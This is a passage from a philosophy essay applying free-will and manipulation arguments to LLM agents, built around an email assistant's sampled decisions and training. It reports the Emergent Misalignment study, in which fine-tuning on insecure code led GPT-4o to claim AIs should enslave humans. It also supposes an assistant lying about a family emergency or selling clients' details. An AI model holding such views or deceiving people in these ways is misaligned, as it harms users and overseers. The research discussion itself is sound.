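With the scores from the earlier example, a thousand draws at T = 1 give about 665 acceptances, 245 refusals and 90 requests for details. At T = 0.5 they give about 867, 117 and 16. The counts vary between batches of a thousand, but at T = 1 about 19 batches in 20 will have between 635 and 695 acceptances.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes an app that showed students this variation in games of Twenty Questions with a language model. In one reported game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered inconsistently, after the same history, when asked whether the hidden object was "relatively small". One reply was yes, because the object was "compact enough to be carried", and another was no, because such things were "typically too large". Each answer left different objects possible, so the rest of the game could go quite differently. The model gave a sensible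 reason for each answer, as Alice would whether she lied or not, so a sensible reason is not evidence that the agent controlled which way the choice went.

Resampling differs from van Inwagen's story in that it restores the prompt but not the seed. A full rollback would restore the seed, along with everything else that can affect the output, such as the load on the server. The table shows how often the assistant would accept in a thousand runs.

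| What happens in each run | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, new seed | about 665 | about 867 |
| Full rollback, pseudorandom generator | all or none | all or none |
| Full rollback, undetermined physical noise | about 665 | about 867 |

If the sampling uses a pseudorandom generator, a thousand varied replies are no evidence that more than one reply was possible on any occasion. Resampling is then closer to a compatibilist test. Cogley notes that Fischer and Ravizza ask what an agent would do in relevantly similar situations, whereas a rollback tests what it would do in exactly the same one. Resampling is a fair imitation of a rollback only if the noise is undetermined. The engineer would also have to delete any record of the first reply from the assistant's memory, since Alice remembers nothing of earlier replays.

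Another difference is that van Inwagen's observers have to work out Alice's probabilities by watching her, while the engineer can calculate the assistant's before drawing the first sample.

### Whether free choices have probabilities at all

In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak rejects step 3, the claim that the proportion would settle. Van Inwagen seems to rely on the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in many tosses almost certainly approaches the coin's probability of landing heads. But the law applies only to events that have a probability, and the argument is supposed to establish that Alice's lie has one. Nothing in the story prevents her from lying once, then telling the truth 9 times, lying 90 times, telling the truth 900 times and so on. The share of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. An incompatibilist could therefore agree that no act with a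 definite probability is free, and hold that free acts have no definite probability.

This defence isn't available for the assistant, because the sampling formula gives exact probabilities for its outputs. These probabilities hold only given the prompt and the temperature. Buchak allows a free act to have a probability given certain other facts, but she thinks this doesn't extend to someone else's free act. If Mary's free act leaves Alice with a definite probability of lying, an incompatibilist of this kind will probably say that Alice isn't free. The engineer who writes the prompt and sets T = 1 is in Mary's position, because those choices leave the assistant with definite probabilities.

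Schlosser accepts Buchak's criticism of step 3 but thinks it helps libertarians very little. If Alice judges that her reasons for honesty are much stronger than her reasons for lying, those reasons should make honesty more likely. It's hard to see how they could unless both options have probabilities of some kind. The probabilities might be vague, such as "about 0.8" or "higher than that of lying", but that would not weaken the worry about chance. Agent-causal libertarians can still say that Alice has a basic power to settle the matter. Schlosser finds this answer credible but says it assumes the control that needed explaining.

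An engineer can measure the influence Schlosser describes. Suppose adding the instruction to protect Thursdays lowers the score for "accept" from 2 to 0. The probability of accepting at T = 1 then falls from 0.67 to 0.21. If the instruction counts as one of the assistant's reasons, the assistant has the limited control that Schlosser grants Alice. No one has found that it has any further power to settle whether it accepts.

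### What a settled frequency is evidence of

In a 2022 blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss argues against inferring chance from settled frequencies. Over many replays, the proportion of Alice's choices could settle on a split, she could do the same thing every time, or the proportion could never settle. These results can't all be evidence against her control, because if some should lower our confidence in it, another should raise it. Pruss thinks that identical replays suggest compulsion. A proportion that never settles is even more disorderly, and any neat pattern in it would be a fluke, because Alice can't remember earlier replays and so can't create the pattern deliberately. Since neither result supports control, a settled split can't count against it.

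The claim about identical replays is the weak point. A commenter on the post imagined a man who saves his wife from death in every replay, which most people would see as a sign of devotion. Compatibilists would say the same of Luther. If identical replays can be evidence of control, then replays that settle into a stable split between outcomes can be evidence against it. Pruss answers that a man with no good reason to let his wife die isn't really choosing between two options.

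Pruss's argument makes little difference for the sampler, even if it succeeds. We don't need to infer from the 665 acceptances that a random draw produced them, because the engineer built the random draw into the sampler.

Cogley accepts that the proportion would settle and asks whether it fits what the agent cares about. He compares three people who each stop on their way to an important business meeting to help someone who is being assaulted.

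- **Anne** thinks she has about equally good reasons to help and to go to the meeting. She helps in about half the replays.
- **Jan** firmly believes that she should help, and has resolved to, but she is weak-willed. She also helps in about half the replays.
- **Stan** is as committed as Jan. He helps in 978 replays out of a thousand.

Cogley thinks Jan has much less control than the others, although her frequencies are the same as Anne's. In his view, acting differently in different replays reduces control only when the frequencies don't match the agent's commitments. He admits that Anne can't select exactly which option she will take, but says she has all the control anyone could expect. Van Inwagen would probably say that the control she lacks is the kind he was worried about.

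Cogley's test carries over to the sampler better than the other replies do, partly because it works equally well with pseudorandom numbers. It needs a measure of the assistant's commitments. The assistant's written assessment of the reasons on each side might be a better measure than the scores, because the frequencies at T = 1 would fit the scores automatically. If the assistant writes that accepting is clearly best and then accepts only 665 times, it resembles Jan. Lowering T to about 0.26 would raise the figure to about 978, so an engineer can make the assistant resemble Stan instead without changing the model's weights or instructions.

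Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that language models fail to produce outputs that match their own probability estimates. Powerful models can convert a supplied random seed into the right distribution, but they are bad at sampling from it directly. An assistant asked to accept three in ten invitations at random may therefore accept a quite different share.

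Cogley also discusses a reply by John Martin Fischer. Suppose a woman is responsible for raising her hand, and someone adds a machine that does nothing half the time and otherwise stops her from choosing to raise it. She now raises her hand in only half the replays, but she still seems responsible whenever the machine does nothing. Cogley objects that the machine interferes from outside, whereas the variation in Alice's replays comes from Alice herself. The sampler isn't really comparable to Fischer's machine, because no part of the system makes a choice before the draw. If the assistant had already chosen the most likely token, the draw would act like the machine, leaving that choice alone 665 times and overruling it 335 times.

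### The argument without the word "chance"

Laura Ekstrom objected that van Inwagen's argument shifts between two senses of "chance", undetermined and pointless, much like the senses Wiggins distinguished. Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* restates the argument to avoid the word "chance".

His example is Clara, who can accept a bet by turning a key on a machine called the Randomizer. The machine then lights a red or a white lamp, each with probability 0.5. Without her knowledge, scientists have also put a Mini-randomizer in her brain. When it works, it scrambles the signals involved in her decision and makes turning the key and refusing equally likely. It works half the time. By coincidence, the two choices are also equally likely when it fails. Shabo argues:

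1. Once Clara turns the key, it isn't up to her which lamp lights.
2. When the Mini-randomizer works, her choice is no more up to her than the lamp is.
3. When it fails, her choice is no more up to her than when it works.
4. So her ordinary, undetermined choice isn't up to her.

Libertarians will want to reject step 3 because Clara acts on her own reasons when the device fails but not when it works. Shabo accepts this difference but thinks it isn't enough, because Clara has reasons both to accept the bet and to decline it, and acting on one set doesn't make it up to her which set she acts on.

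Step 3 needs no argument for an assistant that uses physical noise, because its ordinary operation already includes a randomizer. In the assistant's favour, its goals affect its probabilities, while the Mini-randomizer makes the options equally likely whatever Clara's reasons are. But Shabo asks what is up to the agent once the probabilities are set, and for the assistant the answer seems to be nothing. A compatibilist can accept that and say that influencing the probabilities is the control that matters.

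### Whether the model's contribution is in the draw

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies a similar thought directly to language models. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that they can't be morally responsible:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, which means that its states are about something for the agent itself. It must also be able to take its actions as its own.
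3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both of these features.
5. So they aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet's example of a state without intrinsic intentionality is a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. He uses sampling to support step 4, saying that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", even though different replies to the same prompt may look like choices.

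*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) stresses that the model computes the probabilities and not the next word. Suppose the random number is 0.40. Without the instruction to protect Thursdays, the assistant accepts the invitation. With the instruction, which lowers the score for "accept" to 0, the same number gives "decline". The goal changed the reply by changing the probabilities. Replacing the random number generator with another one would leave the pattern of replies unchanged. If the assistant contributes anything to its decisions, it does so through the probabilities, and this could be true even though the random draw does not seem to be a choice.

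Keshet includes greedy decoding in his list of sampling strategies, although it involves no randomness. His conclusion would be the same for a greedily decoded model, so it must rest on intrinsic intentionality and ownership of actions. He says that his view is compatible with compatibilism, but that models fail even the compatibilist's conditions because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they don't respond to reasons. However, a system could learn to respond to reasons from statistical patterns, and researchers can test whether it does. It is much harder to test whether its states mean anything to the system itself, because Keshet doesn't accept the right behaviour as proof.

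He also writes that training doesn't use sampling, which is true of the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. But developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A lucky draw can then permanently change the probabilities, although which draws do so depends on the scoring rule.

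### Choices spread over thousands of tokens

So far the assistant has decided with a single token. An LLM agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts, and perhaps sampling so many tokens amounts to something more like deliberation. Keshet thinks it does not, because the same mechanism produces every token.

The mathematics partly supports him. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

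P(x_1, ..., x_n) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × ... × p(x_n | x_1, ..., x_(n−1))

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that drawing tokens one at a time is exactly equivalent to drawing the whole text at once. Drawing a thousand tokens is like spinning an enormous wheel once, with a slice for every possible text. The luck objection applies to the whole text as it does to a single token.

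The frequencies depend on where the replay starts. Suppose the assistant's reasoning turns to the client's contract with probability 0.6, and it then accepts with probability 0.9. Otherwise it dwells on the lost writing time and accepts with probability 0.1. A thousand runs from the beginning give about 580 acceptances, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A thousand runs give about 900 if they start after the assistant has written about the contract, and about 100 if they start after it has written about the writing time. Most of the luck is in which consideration comes up, as in the two-stage theories. Van Inwagen returns Alice to one minute before she speaks, and her frequencies might also have been very different if he had chosen an hour or a second.

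Sampling is also unlikely to follow the most likely path through a long text. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at each of 20 steps, the chance of drawing it every time is about one in 8.6 million. But the decision can be much more stable than the wording, because later tokens can correct a bad step. If nearly every line of reasoning leads to the conclusion that the assistant should accept, it might accept in 980 of 1,000 runs without ever writing the same text twice.

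A compatibilist would see a great difference between this assistant and one that accepts 580 times, provided that its reasons keep the decision stable. On van Inwagen's argument, the two are alike, because even a heavily biased coin lands by chance.

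## Whether being designed and trained takes away freedom

The luck objection concerns choices that nothing settles. LLM agents also raise the opposite worry, because other people settled much of how they choose. Developers pick the training data, reward some answers over others, and often write instructions that the agent reads before every task. A man who found out that someone had arranged his character like this would probably wonder whether his choices were his own.

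Some incompatibilists have built an argument on that reaction. If a manipulated person isn't free, they ask, why would someone whose character came from ordinary causes be any freer? They aim the argument at compatibilism, but a few writers have applied it to machines.

### Professor Plum and the button

The best-known version comes from the hard incompatibilist Pereboom. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Each time Plum meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed. No irresistible desire drives him, he approves of the desire he acts on, and his reasoning responds to reasons, sometimes including moral ones. The cases differ in what made his reasoning so selfish:

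- Case 1: Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to think, which makes his reasoning more selfish. They know that he will then decide to kill White, and he wouldn't have done so otherwise.
- Case 2: Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and in these circumstances that leads to the killing.
- Case 3: His home and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it.
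- Case 4: He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes produced the same reasoning.

The argument then runs:

1. Plum isn't morally responsible in Case 1.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility changes between Cases 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, or between 3 and 4.
3. So Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either.
4. The best explanation is that, in every case, causes beyond his control determine his decision.
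5. So nobody whose decisions are determined in this way is responsible for them, in the basic-desert sense.

In the 2001 version of Pereboom's Case 1, which McKenna summarises in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, the neuroscientists produced Plum's every state moment by moment. Critics replied that this Plum wasn't an agent, so Pereboom reduced the interference to one press of a button and specified the dose. Plum needs at least 15 units of extra selfishness to decide to kill White, and he gets exactly 15. If he had just heard about a pay rise, he would have needed 16, and the same dose would not have led him to kill White. His reasoning still responds to his circumstances, much as it would after bad news or a nasty smell.

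Engineers can do something similar to a language model with activation steering. They record the model's internal activity on two sets of texts, such as refusals and acceptances, and calculate the average difference. Adding that difference to its activity during a later forward pass pushes the model towards refusing. Suppose the email assistant uses greedy decoding and scores "accept" at 2 and "decline" at 1. A push that raises "decline" to 2.1 makes it refuse. If the client had mentioned that her contract was up for renewal, "accept" might have scored 2.5, and the same push would have failed.

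The other cases also have rough equivalents:

| Case | What shapes Plum's reasoning | Nearest equivalent for an LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A button press before he deliberates | Steering its internal activity |
| 2 | Programming at the start of his life | A system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's messages |
| 3 | Strict training in childhood | Training on answers that show values its developers chose |
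| 4 | Ordinary causes | Learning to predict text that people wrote for other purposes |

The system prompt is the loosest match to Plum's case. Plum has no idea what the neuroscientists did, whereas a model processes its system prompt as text and can weigh it against what the user asks, so the prompt is more like an employer's instructions. Steering and training don't give the agent any text to weigh.

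An engineer who wants Thursdays kept free could use any of the first three methods, and a model might also pick up the habit from busy people's emails. If all four assistants respond to invitations in the same way, a compatibilist test based only on their present behaviour will give them all the same result. Pereboom's argument is an objection to this kind of test.

The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested that people judge Case 1 harshly because they expect the neuroscientists to increase the dose if 15 units fail. Pereboom answers by stipulating that their equipment can't produce more than 15. Developers have no such limit, and they usually train a model, test it, and train it again until it behaves roughly as they want. If the assistant had started with a stronger tendency to accept meetings, they would have trained it for longer. Ordinary causes aren't adjusted to reach a chosen result,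 so anyone who shares Nahmias's suspicion has more reason to doubt the freedom of a trained assistant than that of an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from 2006, involves no interference with a living person. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its laws. From these she works out that a zygote, or fertilised egg, with a particular arrangement of atoms will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates the zygote in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later her son, Ernie, a healthy and self-controlled adult, thinks carefully, judges that a certain act is best, and does it. The argument, which Fischer quotes in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, is short:

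1. Ernie never acts freely or bears moral responsibility for what he does, because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

To support step 2, Mele imagines a second universe where blind forces produce the same zygote at the same time, and Ernie lives the same life. Ernie had no say in either universe about what caused the zygote, what the rest of the world was like or what the laws were. Mele is undecided about step 1, so he doesn't accept the conclusion.

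Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If the answer is determinism alone, step 1 assumes what the argument is meant to prove. If Diana's planning is part of the answer, Ernie differs from ordinary people and step 2 is false. This is a serious problem for the zygote argument as Mele words it, since step 1 includes the word "because". Pereboom's version seems less vulnerable, because he starts from the judgment that Plum isn't responsible and only then looks for the best explanation.

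One defence of step 1, which Mele mentions, is that Diana causes Ernie's behaviour much as robot designers program their machines. Hallman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Zygotes, and Free Will*, assumes that strong AI, roughly a machine with a genuine mind, is possible. She argues that such a robot couldn't act freely, because its design would leave it without the necessary control. She concludes that humans wouldn't be free either if they were determined in the appropriate way, since the robot wouldn't differ from them in any relevant way.

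Ernie is probably a better starting point than the robot, because nobody doubts that Ernie has a mind. People may judge that a robot isn't free because they doubt that it understands or feels anything, and telling them to assume it has a mind may not remove the doubt. A compatibilist can also reverse Hallman's comparison and argue that if the robot is no different from a normal adult, and normal adults are free, then the robot is free too.

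### Courtenage's case for excusing machines

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, thinks design excuses machines but not people. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling how they choose. Suppose X wants Z to suffer. If X blocks every option Y has that wouldn't hurt Z, Y may still want one of the remaining options and be responsible for choosing it. If X secretly plants beliefs and desires that make Y want to hurt Z, Y isn't responsible. Robert Kane calls the second case covert nonconstraining control, because Y does what he wants but X has secretly arranged what he wants.

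On this account, designing a machine always amounts to such control. People build machines to achieve their own goals and need some assurance that the machines will do so. The design must therefore determine what the machine seeks and how it pursues it. The machine knows as little about this as Y knows about X.

Courtenage argues that randomness wouldn't help. A person who rolls a die to decide whom to harm chose to rely on the die, but a machine's designers chose its random element for it. Manipulation cases support the same conclusion. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe Paru, a gentle woman. Overnight, manipulators replace her values with a killer's. Nothing determines whether she will then kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. She kills the first neighbour, and most people would still hesitate to blame her, although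 she could have done otherwise in the strict sense. An email assistant that someone has trained to leak private information is in a similar position if a quantum random number generator selects whose information it leaks.

Courtenage thinks that rewriting its own code would not make a machine free, because it would judge the changes by standards that came from its original design. Companies are also founded for a purpose, but they differ from machines because their human members have free will that the founders didn't design, and these members can change what the company pursues.

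The argument about rewriting code also applies to people. Strawson's man who decides at thirty to become generous judges by standards he didn't originally choose. If this doesn't excuse him, it can't excuse the machine. The remaining difference is that a designer wanted the machine to be a certain way. But parents and teachers also try to give children particular values, and Courtenage doesn't want to excuse everyone raised this way.

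Courtenage makes an exception for weak design. A robot might be given only the general goal of making humans happy by being happy itself, and have to learn how. Its design might then leave it enough freedom to be responsible, as a good education does for a person. Courtenage doesn't say how much freedom is enough, but he holds that present machines have too little.

LLM agents are hard to place in this scheme. Courtenage gives the example of a facial recognition system that can't stop work over a disagreement with the method. A language model can take on almost any task a user describes, and may well object to the method. But developers also train it in general habits, such as politeness and refusing certain requests, which it brings to every task. Its design therefore puts few limits on which goals it pursues but constrains fairly strongly how it behaves while pursuing them. If the assistant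 refuses a meeting as instructed but invents a family emergency as the excuse, it is less clear that its design accounts for the lie.

### Accepting that the manipulated agent is responsible

Compatibilists answer manipulation arguments in two main ways. In a hard-line reply, they deny that the manipulated agent clearly lacks responsibility. In a soft-line reply, they accept that he lacks it but point to something that ordinary people have and he doesn't.

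McKenna prefers the hard line, because an incompatibilist can usually adjust a manipulation case to include the missing feature. He starts from Case 4, where Plum is as complex as anyone readers know, had a normal moral education and can feel guilt, gratitude and resentment. Someone undecided about determinism should find it unclear whether he is responsible. If no relevant difference separates the cases, it should be equally unclear in Case 1, where Plum has a button in his brain. McKenna claims no more than this, so he hasn't shown that Plum deserves blame there.

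Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* reports Pereboom's answer that an undecided reader should treat the question as still open to new considerations, and Case 1 may be one. Considering the neuroscientists in that case may therefore resolve the reader's initial doubt.

Fischer argues that Ernie can be responsible for his act even if Diana created him to perform it. In Fischer's version, a couple called John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident when their contraception fails, and he grows up to do the same act. Fischer then changes the couple's intentions step by step. First they want a child, then a certain kind of child, and finally they conceive him at that precise moment to bring about that very act. None of these intentions seems to affect whether Ernie is responsible thirty years later, so replacing the couple with Diana shouldn't either. Fischer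 admits that someone who starts with Diana may reach the opposite conclusion, and calls the result a stalemate.

A developer's intentions seem just as irrelevant to how the assistant weighs an invitation. If the assistant picked up a habit of protecting Thursdays from ordinary text, finding out that an engineer had wanted that habit wouldn't change what the assistant does. This supports List's claim that AI systems could have free will more than it supports the claim that they could deserve blame. McKenna's readers are unsure whether to blame Plum partly because he has a moral education and moral feelings, and no one has established that an LLM agent has anything comparable.

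Even if an agent is responsible for what it does, its designer may be in no position to blame it. De Marco and Cyr describe an argument by Patrick Todd in which God designs a deterministic world, knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it. It seems absurd for God to blame Ernie, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. His critics suggest instead that God is an accomplice, which would leave everyone else free to blame Ernie. This explanation fits the AI case well. If an assistant sells clients' details, the clients can blame it even when the developer who trained it to do so can't decently complain.

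### Whether training bypasses anything

Mele's main soft-line idea is that an agent's history matters. He imagines Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on earth, and Chuck, who worked hard to become wholeheartedly cruel. One night psychologists erase Sally's values and replace them with Chuck's. In the morning she is surprised by a desire to kill her neighbour, reflects on it, finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and kills him. Most people would blame Chuck for a murder but not Sally, although they now have similar values and ways of thinking. On a bypassing view, the difference is that Sally got her new values without using her own capacity to assess and revise what she cares about.

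Ordinary influences bypass that capacity too, so bypassing can't be enough to excuse an agent. Mele's example is Carl, who has sworn off snacks. A manipulator flashes hidden messages that give him a resistible urge to eat about once a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Carl still seems responsible for those snacks. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, sets out the much narrower condition that Mele now defends. In outline, an agent isn't directly responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

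1. For years, the agent's values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. The agent was morally responsible for having those values.
3. A recent change that bypassed the agent's capacities, and to which the agent didn't consent, suddenly and radically transformed those values and made the act attractive.
4. Because of the change, either the agent can't bring itself to do otherwise, or only the new values give it any ability to do so.

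Suppose an assistant has kept clients' secrets for two years, and engineers retrain it overnight to sell them. This resembles Sally's case. But Mele's condition excuses the assistant only if it was responsible for its earlier discretion (clause 2), so the condition can't explain why a machine that was never responsible for anything isn't responsible now.

A new model has no earlier values for its first training to replace, so the condition can't excuse it either. The same is true of Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he was born. As De Marco and Cyr point out, bypassing views can't distinguish him from any other agent in a deterministic world. Pereboom reports that Fischer excuses Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 2, because Fischer requires an agent's way of reasoning to be its own. So the soft line gives no reason to think that a machine's original design takes away its freedom.

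It isn't obvious when a model's original design ends, though. A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a letter by a saint or by a swindler, and it seems to have no settled values of its own. Further training on selected answers then gives it a fairly stable character. This is more like bringing up a child than like reprogramming Sally. Retraining an agent that has already behaved consistently for a long time more plausibly counts as bypassing, especially if the agent's own assessment of the change plays no part in the process.

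### When nobody intends the result

Another kind of soft-line reply is that the manipulator makes the difference, because Plum and Sally carry out somebody else's plan and ordinary people don't. Machine-induction cases test this by removing the planner. In one by Xiaofei Liu, which De Marco discusses, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random. Nobody designed or controls the machine. The signals shape his character and thoughts, he meets the usual compatibilist conditions, and he kills White.

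If Plum still isn't responsible, the lack of a manipulator can't be what makes ordinary people responsible. Liu accepts that Plum is responsible, because he thinks this Plum is no different from anyone else in a deterministic world. He then argues that bypassing views imply either that everyone is excused along with Plum or that Plum is responsible, which is the hard-line position. De Marco replies that it depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly replace the values of a man who could never have wanted to kill, he is like Sally, and a bypassing view can excuse him without excusing people who have never undergone such a change. If they only nudge him now and then, he is more like Carl.

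Developers are between Diana and the random machine. She foresees one exact act, while they mostly aim at general tendencies and often get something else. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. When the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared.

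The researchers chose the flawed code, but not the opinions about enslaving humans. If an agent is excused only for what a manipulator intended, the model has an excuse for the code but not for the opinions. More generally, a model would be more responsible for bad values if its developers had tried to give it good ones than if they had chosen the bad ones. It's hard to believe that a developer's mistake could make a model more responsible. Pereboom avoids this problem because he thinks the model has no more control over its values in one case than in the other.

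On a bypassing view, the experiment looks a little like Sally's night, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to be helpful and harmless. But most of the retrained model's answers were still not misaligned, whereas Sally woke up wholeheartedly cruel. Under Mele's condition, the retraining would also excuse the model only if it had been responsible for its earlier good behaviour.

The manipulation argument doesn't fail just because the designer's foresight is imperfect. De Marco and Cyr report that Deery and Nahmias think it does, since not even Diana could predict Ernie's act perfectly. But if we add a small chance that Ernie faints just before he acts, Diana can no longer be certain what he will do. When he stays conscious and does as she planned, he doesn't seem any more responsible than he would be without that chance. Developers can also foresee much of what an assistant will do. They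 may not know which stranger will ask it for a client's address, but they may know that it will almost certainly refuse.

### Giving a machine the wish to serve

Whether Ernie is responsible for his act is a different question from whether Diana treated him badly. The same distinction applies to machines, but the second question arises only for a machine with moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Suppose developers train a future assistant with moral status to want nothing more than to look after its user's calendar. It never feels forced, and it enjoys its work.

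Steve Petersen defends making artificial beings that want to serve in *Designing People to Serve* (2011). Roughly, he thinks a being that gets what it wants has no obvious complaint, and that people don't choose where their basic desires come from either. Adam Bales disagrees in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), arguing that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

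Bales's conclusion can't rest on the idea that training overrode what the assistant wanted, because it wanted nothing before training. A human comparison suggests another basis. Suppose parents arrange, before their daughter is born, that she will long to keep house for them. She grows up contented, and her daily choices meet every compatibilist condition. Many people would still think her parents wronged her by deciding the main question of her life for their own benefit. Fischer could agree, because Diana's intentions may matter a great deal to whether she used Ernie even if they are irrelevant to whether he is responsible.

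Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), give the example of a conscious spacecraft designed to want to die on a scientific mission into the Sun. They think its eagerness doesn't make the mission acceptable. On their view, an AI with the moral status of a human should have enough self-respect to give its own interests proper weight, and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers gave it.

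An assistant with that freedom might decide it would rather not manage calendars. Courtenage's point about why people build machines then becomes a practical problem, because developers want assurance that the assistant will keep doing its job. They could avoid the conflict by giving the wish to serve only to systems without moral status, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which systems lack it.

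## Deliberating without knowing what one will choose

Developers who train an assistant to keep doing its job may be almost certain that it will decline a Thursday meeting, but the assistant still has to read the invitation and work out a reply. Similarly, in a deterministic world, the past would fix what people choose, but they wouldn't know their choice until they had thought about it. Some philosophers think deliberation only requires options to be epistemically open, meaning open as far as the agent knows.

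### Deliberating as a determinist

Van Inwagen argues that nobody can deliberate about an act without believing they can perform it. If so, people who think determinism leaves them only one possible act contradict themselves whenever they deliberate. A natural reply is that they don't know which act that is.

Ignorance alone isn't enough, though. Van Inwagen imagines a man in a room with two doors who believes one of them is locked but doesn't know which. As far as he knows, he might leave by either. He can deliberate about which handle to try first, but it makes no sense for him to deliberate about which door to leave by.

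The philosopher Tomis Kapitan therefore proposed two conditions in 1986. Deliberators must presume that they would take each option if they chose it, and that nothing they already believe settles which one they will choose. The man in the room fails the first condition. Pereboom later worked out a more exact version. Suppose Nora is deciding whether to accept an invitation. To deliberate rationally, she must meet two conditions:

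1. **Openness.** She isn't certain that she will accept or that she won't, and likewise for declining. Each option is also consistent with everything she treats as settled, or, if it isn't, she doesn't believe that there is a conflict.
2. **Efficacy.** She believes that if her deliberation led her to judge accepting best, she would normally accept on that basis, and likewise for declining.

Nora can meet both conditions while believing in determinism. She may think that the past has already ruled out one of her replies, much as the man thinks that one door is locked. But determinism wouldn't frustrate her choice as the locked door could frustrate his, because she would still give whichever reply she judged best.

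Pereboom's conditions specify when it is rational to deliberate. Meeting them doesn't show that Nora has free will, and Pereboom thinks she lacks the kind that basic desert requires. If the email assistant has beliefs at all, it could meet the conditions too, because its prompt describes working tools for accepting and declining and need not specify which one it will use.

### Probabilities for one's own options

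Pereboom rules out certainty about what one will do, but Nora might still think there is a 90% chance that she will decline. The decision theorists Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi go further and hold that agents can't coherently assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

One argument starts from the idea that the bets people will accept reveal their probabilities. Suppose Nora would rather decline an invitation than accept it, by a margin worth $3 to her, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she accepts the invitation. At any price below $7, she is better off buying the ticket and accepting than declining without it. Paying up to $7 for a $10 prize would normally indicate a probability of 70%. But Nora would have declined without the ticket and will accept with it, so her top price reflects how much she prefers declining, not how likely she thought she was to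 accept.

Levi also argued that self-prediction would leave decision theory with nothing to do:

1. Suppose Nora is certain that she will choose the best option, and she knows that declining is best.
2. Then she is certain that she won't accept.
3. An option that she is certain she won't take isn't open to her, so declining is her only option.
4. A rule for choosing among her options then has nothing to rule out.

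Levi concluded that deliberators can't take it for granted that they will choose rationally.

Alan Hájek, a critic of the thesis, replies that the ticket shows only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of belief. Nora's colleague might know exactly what Nora knows about her habits and reasonably put her chance of declining at 90%. It would be odd if Nora could no longer reasonably hold that opinion once she started deliberating. James Joyce, another decision theorist, thinks deliberators can have such beliefs, but that the beliefs are unusual because they help make themselves true.

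The critics seem right that people can have such probabilities. Levi and Spohn's thesis still holds in a weaker form. Nora shouldn't use the 90% as a reason to decline, because it summarises the reasons she already has. An assistant that reads in its notes that it declined the last 200 Thursday invitations could make this mistake and keep declining when its user no longer cares about Thursdays.

The 0.67 that a sampler assigns to "accept" describes how the program will behave. It is not the assistant's prediction of its own choice, and the assistant needn't have any opinion about it. If the assistant writes "I will probably decline" in its chain of thought, it is predicting its own choice, and that prediction becomes part of the text that determines the reply.

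### When the chooser reads the forecast

In 1960, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, used this kind of feedback to argue that free choices are logically indeterminate even if brains are entirely mechanical. Suppose a scientist has read the whole state of Nora's brain and calculated that she will decline. If Nora came to believe the forecast, her brain would change, and the calculation would no longer describe it. The scientist could instead look for a forecast that would be correct if she believed it. But that forecast would describe her brain only if she believed it, so she would make no mistake by disbelieving it. MacKay concluded that no forecast exists that Nora would be right to believe and wrong to reject.

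Whether a forecast of a choice has this weakness depends on how the agent reacts to it. Here are three versions of the email assistant, each with a forecast of its reply in its prompt:

| How the assistant treats the forecast | Forecast "accept" | Forecast "decline" | Which forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and protects Thursdays | It declines | It declines | "Decline" |
| Goes along with it | It accepts | It declines | Either |
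| Does the opposite | It declines | It accepts | Neither |

MacKay's argument fits the second assistant well, because either forecast is correct if the assistant believes it, and the assistant isn't obliged to accept either one beforehand. It doesn't fit the first, because the forecast "decline" is true whether or not that assistant believes it, so the assistant would be wrong to reject it. MacKay was describing the complete state of a brain, which any new belief changes, but many different brain states can lead to the same choice.

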